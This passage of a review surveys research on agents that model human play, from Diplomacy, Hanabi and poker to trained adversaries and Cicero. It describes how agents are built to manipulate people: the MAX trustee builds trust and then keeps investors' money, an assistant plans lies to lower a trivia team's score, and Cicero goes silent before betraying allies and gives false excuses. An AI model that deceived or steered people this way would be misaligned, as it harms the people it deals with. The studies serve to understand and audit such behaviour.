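None of these scores shows that the agent identifies its partner's style. The vector controls the simulated partner, and the agent doesn't receive it. In a preliminary experiment, Liang and colleagues gave the vector to the agent, which learned faster at first but got worse with longer training.

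### Search that stays close to human play

Training with varied simulated partners may be enough in a small kitchen, but some games have far too many possible conventions to cover this way. Language is the extreme case. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes that agents free to invent their own way of communicating would almost certainly not develop English.

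One solution is to let an agent improve on human play while penalising it for moving too far away. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, call their version of this piKL. It starts with a policy $\tau_i$ cloned from human games, then searches for a policy $\pi_i$ that maximises

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i).$$

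Here, $u_i$ is the expected reward given the other players' policies $\pi_{-i}$, and the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the agent's policy is from the clone's. The weight $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the others' policies are fixed and action $a$ is worth $Q(a)$, the best policy is

$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10% of the time, but B is worth 0.1 more. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent chooses B 11% of the time, almost as rarely as people do. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it chooses B 23% of the time, and with $\lambda = 0.01$ almost always. If two orders are worth the same, the agent prefers the one people use more often, whatever the value of $\lambda$. It therefore follows human conventions unless it gains enough by departing from them.

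Jacob and colleagues first tested a closely related form of search on chess and Go. Without search, the version of Maia that imitates chess players rated about 1900 predicted 53.2% of their moves. Moderate search raised this to 54.3%, while search that put less weight on the human policy lowered it to 52.4%. For players rated about 1100, the gain was only 0.2 points. This fits the idea that strong players plan further ahead, so a model that assumes they are trying to win predicts their moves better than one that only imitates them.

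They then tested piKL on no-press Diplomacy, where players can't negotiate through messages but still have to work together, for instance by ordering their armies to support someone else's attack.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Result in no-press Diplomacy |
|---|---|
| Infinite (the clone itself) | Predicts human orders well but plays weakly |
| 0.1 | Predicts about as well as the clone and scores 1.4 times as much |
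| 0.001 | Scores about 5% higher than search with no penalty and predicts human orders about 6% better |
| 0 (no penalty) | Plays strongly but predicts human orders poorly |

A small penalty thus both improved the agent's results and made it more human-like. The scores came from games against six copies of the clone, so an agent was right to expect its neighbours to act like people.

### Diplodocus

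Bakhtin and colleagues extended piKL from search during a game to training, and used it to build an agent called Diplodocus. It learns through self-play, but the penalty is always for departing from the same cloned policy, so the agent can't gradually drift away from human conventions. During planning, it draws each player's $\lambda$ from a range of values that represent different types of player, from those who stick closely to human habits to those who mostly pursue reward. Diplodocus itself then plays with a small $\lambda$ and assumes the other players don't know this.

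In a 200-game tournament, 62 people played against four agents, with one agent and six people in each game. An average player would score about 14%. The ranks below are based on Elo ratings and include only the 43 participants, human or artificial, who played at least five games.

| Agent | Use of human games | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Training stays close to human play | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
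| Diplodocus-Low | Training can move further away | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Trained as a best response to the clone | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Trained by self-play with no human games | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The gap between DORA and the others is good evidence that human data matters in this game. An earlier DORA had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy without any human data, so its weakness here probably comes from having to deal with human neighbours. The tournament's margins of error are too wide to rank Diplodocus against BRBot or the best human players. Three expert players judged the agents' games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

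Starting from human play isn't enough. Bakhtin and colleagues retrained another agent that began as a clone of human players and then improved through ordinary self-play. In games among a mixed group of AI agents, its average score was 15%, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus, and it became worse at predicting human orders as training went on. BRBot scored 18% in the same group. It had trained against clones, which blunder more than people do, so it may have learned to rely on mistakes that other players don't make. Cicero later combined planning like Diplodocus's with negotiation.

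### Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give a limited number of hints to help one another play cards in the right order. Carroll and colleagues describe agents that trained together and learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that a player's newest card could be played. A partner who hadn't trained with them wouldn't understand this straight away.

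Jacob and colleagues found that search with a penalty scored much higher than a cloned policy in Hanabi and predicted human moves about as well or better. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) trains a partner for people. It uses a range of penalty weights to model players of different skill, then trains a best response to them that also stays close to the clone. A player who receives a hint must infer which cards would have led their partner to give it, and the right inference depends on the partner's policy. Because every policy stays near the same clone, these inferences remain roughly correct even as the policies improve.

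A 2025 benchmark for Hanabi, the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2), tests agents by pairing them with models trained on human games, which stand in for people. This makes tests cheap and repeatable, but a high score with a stand-in may not carry over to people. In the onion kitchen, Liang and colleagues' clone-trained agent eventually matched their best agent when each played with a human clone, but with people it scored 53.5 to the best agent's 91.1.

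### Why an agent that others can extort may learn to cooperate

The training partners described so far stay fixed while the agent learns, but in practice a partner may adapt too. TAO adapts to changing opponents through in-context learning, without changing its weights, and *CooT* (2025) applies the same idea to Overcooked. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents that both adapt this way as they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other.

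Their agents learn by reinforcement learning, without any human games. Each agent plays half its matches against another learning agent and half against simple programs. Each program is defined by five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat are special cases. The agent isn't told which partner it has, so it must work this out during the 100-round match.

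Agents trained on this mixture learned to cooperate with each other. When Weis and colleagues removed the simple programs, the agents ended up defecting. The same thing happened when they kept the programs but told the agents at the start who their partner was. Three further experiments suggest why:

- An agent trained only against the simple programs learned to identify its partner during a match and switch to a best response.
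- The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means getting an adaptive partner to cooperate while keeping the larger share of the reward.
- When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within a match and then through changes to their weights.

Using the earlier payoffs, suppose an extorting agent cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects. A partner who always defects ends up earning 1 point a round, one who alternates between cooperating and defecting averages 1.7, and one who always cooperates averages 1.8. Over a long match, the partner therefore does best by always cooperating, even though the extorting agent then averages 3.8 points a round.

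Extortion only works on a partner that responds to how it is treated. An agent that always defects can't be extorted, but it also misses out on the rewards of cooperation. The learning agents have to stay responsive because they also play against simple programs, and a fixed plan would do badly against many of those programs. Each learning agent can then gain by making cooperation worthwhile for the other, and when both do this, they cooperate more. If the agents are told who they face, they don't need to infer it from behaviour, which removes much of the pressure to stay responsive.

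The experiments cover one game with two actions, and no one has shown that the same agents would cooperate with people. The experiments also suggest that a partner who keeps learning could exploit a deployed agent that adapts in context but has frozen weights, since it is in the same position as the frozen agent in the second experiment.

### People may treat an AI partner differently

Games between people can be a misleading guide to how people will treat an AI. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. Each participant played one game for small amounts of money, with either a person or an AI that cooperated as often as people did.

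In the trust game, the first player can either end the game immediately with 30 points each or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player can either give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The other game was a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how often people cooperated.

| Game | US, with a person | US, with an AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI |
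|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

Both differences were statistically significant in the United States, but neither was in Japan. Low expectations of the AI can't explain the American result in the trust game, because the second player chose after the AI had already trusted them. Americans who exploited the AI reported little guilt, averaging 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 in Japan.

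Suppose an AI plays first and uses a model trained on games between Americans. The model predicts that 75% of second players will cooperate, so trusting them should earn 0.75 × 70 = 52.5 points on average, well above the safe 30 from ending the game. If only 34% cooperate with an AI, trusting them earns an average of 23.8 points, and the AI should have ended the game. In Japan, the model would also overestimate cooperation, but trusting people would still be the right choice, earning about 39 points on average.

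These were one-off games between strangers, and people might behave differently with an AI they expect to meet again. The problem is also likely to be smaller in Overcooked, where both players get the same reward, so neither can gain by cheating the other. It could be larger in Diplomacy. People in the Diplodocus tournament knew that every game included an AI but not which player it was, so they couldn't single it out for worse treatment. Diplodocus might do less well against people who could identify it.

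Recording games between people and the agent would help, since those games show how people treat an AI and how they adapt to its habits. Carroll and colleagues suggest doing this repeatedly and retraining the human model each time, because people will react to an improved agent in ways that the previous recordings don't contain.

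## Can an agent learn from recordings how to exploit or steer people?

An agent that can predict how people will respond to it can use those predictions at their expense. In poker games between programs, researchers have measured how much an agent gains by acting on its predictions and how much it risks losing if they are wrong. A few laboratory studies have trained programs on people's recorded choices and then used them to steer new participants towards particular actions. The programs did influence what participants chose, but the games were short and the stakes small.

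### What a wrong model costs

Consider again the rock-paper-scissors player who plays rock 60% of the time and the other two moves 20% each. An agent that always plays paper earns 0.4 points a round from this player. An opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win a point every round. The size of this risk is the policy's exploitability, or how much it can lose to an opponent that plays a best response to it. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the exploitability of player 1's policy $\pi^1$ is

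$$\mathrm{ex}(\pi^1) = \max_{\pi^2}\left[v_1 - u_1(\pi^1, \pi^2)\right],$$

where $u_1$ is player 1's expected reward and $v_1$ is the value of the game, which equilibrium play guarantees. In rock-paper-scissors, that value is zero.

| Agent's policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Earns if the model is right | Can lose if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (33%, 33%, 33%) | 0 | 0 |
| Best response (0%, 100%, 0%) | 0.40 | 1.00 |
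| Best response in a third of rounds, equilibrium in the rest (22%, 56%, 22%) | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| No scissors (33%, 67%, 0%) | 0.27 | 0.33 |

The last policy gets two-thirds of the best response's gain with one-third of its risk. It earns twice as much as the simple mixture above it because it plays rock more often, and rock beats the scissors that a counter-attacking opponent would play.

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found a similar trade-off in two-player Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They typically recorded 5 million hands played by an opposing program, counted how often it took each action in each situation, and computed a best response to those frequencies in a simplified version of the game. They did this for seven programs, then played each response against all seven and against a near-equilibrium strategy. The table shows the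 results for responses to A60, a very weak program, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. For comparison, a player who always folds loses 750.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Average over eight opponents | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the model of A60 | +2,170 | −142 | −701 |
| Restricted Nash response to the same model | +582 | +78 | −45 |
| Near-equilibrium strategy | +93 | +56 | 0 |

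The best response lost to every program except A60, and lost so heavily that its average was negative despite the enormous win.

The researchers computed a restricted Nash response by solving a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability $p$ and can otherwise play whatever hurts the agent most. The solution is an equilibrium strategy when $p$ is 0 and a best response to the model when $p$ is 1. In the rock-paper-scissors example with $p = 0.75$, always playing paper is worth 0.75 × 0.40 − 0.25 × 1.00 = 0.05 a round, while the policy without scissors is worth 0.75 × 0.27 − 0.25 × 0.33, or about 0.12. Johanson and colleagues prove that, for any $p$ above zero, no policy with the same exploitability as the restricted Nash response earns more against the model.

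In the poker tests, the researchers chose $p$ so that each response could lose about 100 in the simplified game. The seven responses averaged between 43 and 78 over the eight opponents, and the near-equilibrium strategy averaged 56, so the method mainly helps an agent that has some idea whom it is facing. The researchers also built an agent that learned during a match which of four responses to use. Against two competition programs written by other people, it won more than the near-equilibrium strategy did, while an agent choosing among four ordinary best responses did poorly.

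### Trusting the model only where it has data

Using a single value of $p$ assumes that the model is equally reliable for every decision, but a log may contain thousands of examples of one decision and none of another. Johanson and Bowling (2009) showed the effect of this mismatch in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, where raising $p$ with fewer than 100,000 observed games made the agent easier to exploit and also reduced its winnings from the actual opponent.

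The kind of game in the log mattered too. The method worked when the opponent's games were against Probe, a program that never folds and calls or raises at random. Probe's odd play forced the opponent into many different situations. A million games of the opponent against a copy of itself were useless for this, because large parts of the game never came up and the model's predictions there were guesses. Logs of people playing sensibly against each other probably have the same weakness.

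Johanson and Bowling's solution, the data-biased response, sets a separate probability for each decision situation $I$. One version uses

$$P_{\text{conf}}(I) = P_{\max}\,\frac{n_I}{s + n_I},$$

where $n_I$ is the number of times the opponent faced that situation in the log, $P_{\max}$ is the highest confidence allowed, and $s$ determines how quickly confidence grows. If $P_{\max}$ and $s$ are both 1, the agent gives the model a weight of 0.5 after one observation and 0.9 after nine. With no observations, the weight is zero, and the agent prepares for the worst.

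Johanson and Bowling found that a similar rule, which increased confidence steadily over the first ten observations, helped slightly even with 100 recorded games. The method could also learn from games the opponent played against itself, although games against Probe were better. But the records showed both players' cards in every game. Ordinary poker logs leave out many of these cards, because a player who wins when the other folds doesn't have to show them.

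Both methods accept some risk. They build on *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004), which proposed limiting an agent's possible loss to a chosen amount $\epsilon$. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) studies a stricter standard called safe exploitation, which requires the agent to expect at least the value of the game over a whole match, whatever the opponent does.

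This rules out exploiting anyone at rock-paper-scissors, since equilibrium play earns zero on average against every opponent and any departure from it could earn less. Exploitation would be possible if the game had a fourth move, "pass", that always gave the other player a point. If the opponent passes once, an agent playing the equilibrium gains a point from that mistake. It can then play paper for one round, risking that point, and still expect at least zero overall. A point won by luck doesn't make the same risk safe, because the agent was equally likely to lose that round. If it gambles after wins, an opponent who knows this can make it lose on average.

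Jeary and Turrini (2023) explain in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that these methods have worked in small games where the equilibrium is usually known in advance. In full no-limit Texas Hold'em, the best programs only approximate one. Jeary and Turrini therefore use a weaker guarantee, based on the most that the agent's own starting strategy could lose.

### An adversary trained on people's choices

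The poker studies needed up to millions of hands from one opponent, far more than most people will ever play. An alternative is to pool short records from many people and learn what they have in common. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did this in three steps:

1. They trained a small recurrent network to predict a person's next choice from that person's earlier choices and rewards and from what was on the screen. The training data came from people whom no adversary was trying to manipulate.
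2. They froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against it. The adversary controlled the rewards, or what appeared on the screen, and earned its own reward when the network behaved as the researchers wanted.
3. They replaced the simulated player with new people. In two of the three tasks, the network continued to follow each person's choices, and the adversary used its internal state to decide what to do next.

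In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, one of which was the adversary's target. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so it couldn't give the target more rewards. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the network on 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% in simulation.

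The adversary began by rewarding the target square. Once a person was choosing it regularly, the adversary assigned rewards to the other square when the person was unlikely to pick it, which used up those rewards without the person seeing them. If the person started choosing the target less, the adversary briefly rewarded it more often. One simulated player tended to return to the target after a single unrewarded try elsewhere, so the adversary placed the other square's rewards immediately after those tries.

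Steering someone this way needn't cost them money. A person who always chose the target would collect about 25 of the 50 rewards, the same as a person who chose at random. The adversary's success therefore shows control over people's choices more than harm to them.

The human recordings were important to this result. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and it steered Q-learning to the target 73.4% of the time. The same adversary steered the network trained on human recordings to the target only 58.1% of the time. Strategies that work on Q-learning evidently don't transfer well to people's habits, at least as the network had learned them.

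The second task tested self-control. People had to press the space bar for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one, which made up a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it received no information about the person doing the task. After training on data from 770 people, it tended to put more of the rare symbols near the end, when mistakes were more likely. The 139 people who received its sequences made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 among people who got random ones.

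### The same method with a selfish or a fair aim

The third task was a ten-round trust game. In every round, a person received 20 units and decided how many to send to a trustee, which was a program. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee chose how much of it to return. For example, if the person sent 10 units, the trustee received 30, and returning a third of that left both with 20.

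To train the network, Dezfouli and colleagues recorded 232 people playing with repayments chosen at random. They then trained two trustees, MAX and FAIR, against the network. MAX received a reward in each round for the amount it kept. FAIR received only a penalty at the end, proportional to the gap between its total earnings and the person's.

MAX started with high repayments, which encouraged people to invest more, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It played with 209 new people and earned significantly more than either FAIR or a trustee that repaid at random. FAIR, tested on 155 people, produced a significantly smaller gap in earnings than either MAX or the random trustee. It also had to build trust, because if a person sends fewer than 5 units, the trustee earns less than the person in that round even if it repays nothing. FAIR therefore repaid generously early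 on, and people invested more as the game continued.

The two trustees learned from the same model of people by the same method and differed only in their reward. The reward determined whether a trustee used people's trust to take their money or to even out the earnings.

These experiments are good evidence that a model can predict responses to situations outside the log, which is one of the harder claims to establish about what it has learned. An adversary's carefully timed rewards and repayments would rarely occur by chance, yet they worked on new people. The training data for the trust game were also unusually suitable. Because the repayments were random, the log showed how people reacted to both generosity and meanness at every stage. A log of ordinary games between people would be a poorer guide, because real trustees choose when to be mean. The network only had to predict how much people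 would invest next, which doesn't require inferring what they wanted or believed.

### Learning to steer a partner without examples

Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversaries inside a learned simulation of people. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) instead trained an agent directly on a log. Offline reinforcement learning uses only recorded data to search for a policy that earns a high reward. That policy can do better than the people in the log by combining parts of different games.

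One example comes from Overcooked. In one recorded game, a player picks up a plate by mistake and leaves it on a counter. In another, a player finds a plate nearby, abandons another job and uses the plate to serve a soup. Neither player was trying to influence anyone, but together the games suggest that leaving a plate near a partner could get the partner to serve the soup.

The algorithm makes this connection through $Q(s,a)$, its estimate of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose a soup served by the partner is worth 40 points, with no discount for delay. The algorithm learns from the second game that having a plate beside the partner can lead to those 40 points, so it values putting the plate there at about 40, even if the player who did so in the first game earned nothing afterwards. Behaviour cloning would only learn how often people leave plates on counters.

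A learned $Q$ can be much too high for actions that nobody tried, and an agent that picks the highest value will tend to choose exactly those actions. Hong and colleagues used conservative Q-learning, which reduces this problem. For each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it minimises

$$\left(Q(s,a) - \left[r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')\right]\right)^2 + \alpha\left(\log\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)} - Q(s,a)\right),$$

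where $a'$ is the action the current policy would take next. The first term makes the value of an action match its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The second lowers the values of alternatives relative to the recorded action, so the agent stays fairly close to things people did.

Hong and colleagues recorded 20 games of 1,200 steps in which pairs of people cooked as usual. In five more games, one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients to counters, without the other player knowing. The researchers then changed the rewards in the log to match two new tasks. In one kitchen, a soup was worth double if the agent's human partner delivered it. In the other, a soup made only of tomatoes was worth double. People following the ordinary rules had no reason to favour these deliveries or soups, so the agent had to change what people did.

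Ten people then played with the trained agents, for 30 games of 400 steps with each method in each kitchen. On both the ordinary task and the new ones, offline reinforcement learning scored higher than three alternatives: a clone of all the players, a clone of the ten highest-scoring recordings, and fictitious co-play, which uses no human data. In one game, the agent put a plate near its partner and went to fetch ingredients for the next soup. The partner dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. Hong and colleagues checked that this manoeuvre did not appear in the log.

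The claim that the agent learned without examples of influence is fair, although the log contained much of what the agent needed. In five recordings, a player deliberately put ingredients on counters, which is close to passing them to a partner. The tests with people were essential because the log couldn't establish that a nearby plate changes what people do. Someone who picks up a plate may have been about to serve the soup anyway, just as the expert's bet in the earlier poker example reflected a card the log didn't show.

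Hong and colleagues also report that teams earned far more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, which they interpret as improving coordination. This is weaker evidence, because a game starts with no soup ready, so teams would earn less in the first 100 steps even if the partner never changed.

### Changing a partner's strategy

Getting someone to pick up one plate is less useful than getting them to work differently for the rest of the game. Hong and colleagues' second experiment gave the agent an estimate of its partner's latent strategy. An encoder $f$ turns the last few steps of play, $h$, into a vector $z$. A decoder $d$ uses the vector, the current state and the agent's action to predict the next state. Training maximises

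$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log d(s' \mid s, a, z)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(f(z \mid h)\,\|\,p_0(z)\right),$$

where $p_0$ is the encoder's distribution for the previous step, so the second term discourages sudden changes in the estimate. Both the policy and its $Q$ values receive $z$, which lets the agent learn that the best action depends on what its partner seems to be doing.

The data for this experiment did include attempts at influence. In each of two new kitchens, the researchers recorded 20 games in which one player knew that all-tomato soups were worth double, while the other knew only that they were missing some information. The kitchens were also open enough for players to block each other.

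The same ten people tested the agents. The agent with the latent strategy earned the most, ahead of one that received the same history but had no separate objective for modelling the partner. In one game, the latent-strategy agent stood between its partner and the onions until the partner turned towards the tomatoes, then returned to its own work.

The most convincing control used a scripted partner that always fetched onions, whatever the agent did. All the methods scored about the same with this partner, so the agent's advantage with people came from how they responded to it, not from better cooking.

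It is less certain that the agent made a lasting change to anyone's strategy. A person who can't reach the onions may take tomatoes only because they are available. A stricter test would stop the agent from blocking after a few minutes and count how often the partner still chose tomatoes. Like the teammate vector in Leroy-Stone's proposal, $z$ may encode little more than which way the partner is walking, and that could be enough for the agent to decide whether to block.

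Hong and colleagues studied inventing new ways to influence people separately from adapting as people's strategies change, and they leave open whether one system could do both. They note that an agent might use its influence to coach people towards a better strategy or to push them towards an objective they don't share. Nothing in the algorithm favours coaching. The researchers created their cooperative tasks by relabelling the rewards in existing recordings, and someone else could relabel the same recordings to reward the agent for its partner's losses.

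### Recent tests and people's resistance

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 use human participants to test whether a program can learn exploitation from recorded play. The clearest is *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025). Teams of three people answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. After discussing each question, each person divided "influence points" among the three people and the assistant, and the team scored the points given to whoever had the right answer. The assistant was right 75% of the time in the first ten rounds, then started trying to lower the team's score.

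The assistant used a network trained on recorded games to predict how people would divide their points, given who had recently been right. The assistant looked five rounds ahead to decide whether giving a wrong answer was worth the trust it would lose. When it lied, it backed the answer of the most accurate person so far, if that person was wrong in that round.

The attack significantly lowered the scores of the 13 teams that faced it (p < 0.01). A second version, based on a psychological model of trust with a few fitted parameters, had a smaller, nonsignificant effect on 12 other teams (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attacks was significant (p < 0.05), and this comparison is the most useful for judging what the recordings added. The comparison with the first ten rounds is less clear, because an assistant that gives more wrong answers will lower a team's score even without a plan,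 and no team played all 25 rounds without an attack.

Teams gave the assistant fewer points as they saw it fail, but Musaffar and colleagues concluded that the teams learned to distrust it too late to avoid significant harm. The teams also failed to shift their trust towards their best player. The researchers think the attack would be largely ineffective in the real world, since the model needs immediate feedback on whether each answer was right.

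Other recent work uses artificial players instead of people. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) applies the two-choice task and the trust game to language models. *StratFormer* (2026) studies exploitation in a small poker game, where researchers can calculate the exact best response to each constructed opponent. Neither shows how well a program could exploit a person who suspects what it is doing.

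People who know they are dealing with an AI may be wary from the start. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes a study of five games in which participants cooperated less when they knew that ChatGPT had made the other player's decisions. They expected it to be selfish and offered it less money, and both sides ended up poorer. This would hurt FAIR as well as a trustee like MAX, which profits only if people invest. An agent that hides that it is an AI avoids this initial suspicion but must still avoid being caught. Repeated games give people more chances to notice a pattern, and as they change their behaviour, the recordings become a worse guide to what they will do.

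An adversary also tends to push people into situations where its model has little data. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their network small partly for this reason, and suggest retraining it on the results whenever people depart from its predictions. Retraining would help an adversary keep up with people who adapt, as long as it could still observe them.

The stakes were also low. Participants in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments received 40 cents, plus one cent for each reward in the two-choice task or each unit in the trust game. People might examine a partner's behaviour more carefully with a month's pay at risk. On the other hand, the trust game lasted only ten rounds, while a company that controls rewards in a popular game could observe its players for months.

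Some people are also much harder to steer than others. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues used networks with only four internal units to analyse adversarial rewards in the two-choice and symbol tasks. They classified 36% of subjects as resistant. A measure of each person's behaviour before any manipulation correlated with susceptibility at −0.60, so it accounted for about a third of the variation in susceptibility.

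George and colleagues propose using such networks to audit systems that control rewards. An auditor would fit a network to each user's behaviour log and look for changes outside the normal range. The auditor would need to distinguish manipulation from ordinary causes, such as a redesigned game or a player getting bored. An adversary could also use the measure of susceptibility to choose targets, since the measure needs only a record of how someone played before the manipulation began.

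## Do games that reward lying teach models to deceive, or to detect deceit?

Players in Diplomacy, and in party games such as Werewolf, talk to each other, unlike MAX, the trustee that built up people's trust and then kept their money without ever sending them a message. In these games, a well-timed lie can decide the outcome. Their logs contain thousands of lies, often alongside the orders or secret roles that expose them. A model could learn from them how to lie, how to recognise a liar, or both. Models that imitate such logs have become better at working out who is on which side, and they repeat some of the falsehoods people tell. The clearest improvement in hiding which side a model is on came when researchers also rewarded the model for the results of its speeches and actions.

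### Bluffs, copied lies and planned deception

Researchers often leave the word "deception" undefined. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% of which gave no formal definition. Under a functional definition, which doesn't depend on what a program is thinking, an agent deceives another if it acts as it does because the act will give the other a false belief that helps the agent. The word "because" implies that the agent would act differently if the other player could not be fooled. A false statement is neither sufficient for deception, since the speaker may be mistaken, nor necessary, since a player can mislead others with a true statement or a troop movement.

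Bluffing in poker can come from optimal play alone. Suppose the pot holds $100, and a player whose hand is equally likely to be unbeatable or worthless can bet another $100. The opponent has to pay $100 to call and wins $200 if the bet was a bluff. If the player never bluffs, the opponent can fold to every bet, and the strong hands win only the pot. The player does better by betting every strong hand and half of the worthless ones. A third of the bets are then bluffs, so calling earns 1/3 × 200 − 2/3 × 100 = 0, and the opponent gains nothing by calling instead of folding. With a pot of $P$ and a bet of $B$, the right share of bluffs is

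$$\frac{B}{P+2B}.$$

A program can compute this ratio from the rules, without any human games or any representation of what the opponent believes. The bluff doesn't depend on secrecy either, because it works even if the opponent knows the ratio. Libratus came close to testing this in 2017, when it beat top professionals at no-limit Texas Hold'em. At the end of each day, its team gave the professionals a record of every hand it had held, and they still lost. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which Noam Brown, who led the team, recalls that Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. By the formula, almost half of such bets can be bluffs. Top players did not use such large bets at the time, so Libratus is unlikely to have picked up the habit from them.

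A model that imitates human messages will lie about as often as people do in similar situations, just as a chess model that imitates human moves reproduces human blunders. Copying a lie requires no goal, so the model may fool someone without having chosen the lie for that purpose.

Planned deception requires predicting how the listener will react and choosing what to say based on that prediction. For example, an Italian player might promise Austria that the army in Venice will stay put, then send it into Trieste. A planner makes this promise because it expects Austria to leave Trieste undefended. An imitator could write the same words in the same situation. If Germany had already warned Austria of the attack, the planner would have no reason to make the promise, but the imitator might still make it if players in the log usually did.

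### How Cicero decides what to write

Cicero is the most instructive case because its planning and its writing are separate. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how they entered it anonymously in an online league in 2022. Over 40 games it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than once. They had data from 125,261 online games, of which 40,408 included messages, almost 13 million in all. In each turn, Cicero goes through these steps:

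1. A model trained on human games predicts every player's orders from the board and the conversations so far.
2. A planning algorithm adjusts the predictions towards orders that would benefit each player, while staying close to human play, much as piKL does.
3. Cicero chooses the orders that should work best for it against those predictions.
4. For each conversation, it forms an "intent", which consists of its own planned orders and a set of orders for the other player. It considers only orders that the other player is reasonably likely to give, and picks whichever of these is best for Cicero.
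5. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes candidate messages to fit the intent.
6. Filters throw out messages that make no sense, contradict the intent or would hurt Cicero's position.

Cicero repeats the planning whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it submits its latest orders.

The language model learned to write from people who sometimes lied. If Bakhtin and colleagues had labelled each message with the orders its sender later gave, the Italian player's promise would have had the label "Venice attacks Trieste". The model would then have learned that a player planning this attack writes "I'm staying in Venice".

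They avoided this by labelling each message with the orders it appeared to promise. They predicted these orders with a separate model, trained only on conversations in which an automatic lie detector classified the player as truthful about their orders. This model would give the Italian player's message the label "Venice stays", so the language model learns to write the promise when staying is the plan. Because senders can change their minds later in a turn, the labelling model was given the conversation only up to the message in question, followed by an artificial message of agreement. On a small test set, the labels matched the content of the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

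During play, Cicero gave the language model the orders it really planned for the current turn. Bakhtin and colleagues write that this maximises Cicero's honesty, at the risk of revealing an attack to its victim. The last filter was partly a response to that risk.

These measures left several gaps. The honest intent covered only the current turn. A model of human play supplied the orders for later turns, so a promise about next year reflected what a person might do, which could differ from what Cicero would do. Cicero could also change its plan after sending a message without saying so. Its messages usually matched the plan, but not always. Experts rated unfiltered messages in 126 situations and found 93% consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a language model that received neither the plan nor the state of the game. An intent also contains only orders, so it did not keep Cicero truthful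 about anything else.

### Was Cicero honest in practice?

Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop Cicero, told Dharna and colleagues that Cicero generally did not lie about its plans. When it intended to betray someone, it stopped writing to them, because its strategic filter rejected all the honest messages it generated about its intentions. It sometimes also went silent when an ally rejected its proposal and suggested one that was worse for Cicero.

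If Cicero was still working with that ally, it would often open the next turn with an excuse such as "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". This was untrue, since Cicero revised its plan every time a message arrived. The excuse worked surprisingly well if Cicero didn't use it repeatedly on the same player. Zijlstra guesses that it came from the training data, where people often write something similar after a silence.

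The excuse looks like a copied lie, because the planning steps deal only with orders and could not have produced it. The silence is closer to planned deception, even though it involves no false statement. The filter rejected honest messages because of the effect they would have, which left an ally mistaken about what Cicero was about to do.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. The players labelled lies in the messages and guessed who was an AI. The researchers also counted broken commitments. If player $i$ tells player $j$ that it will carry out the order $a^{i\to j}$, and its final set of orders is $A^i$, the commitment is broken when

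$$a^{i\to j} \notin A^i.$$

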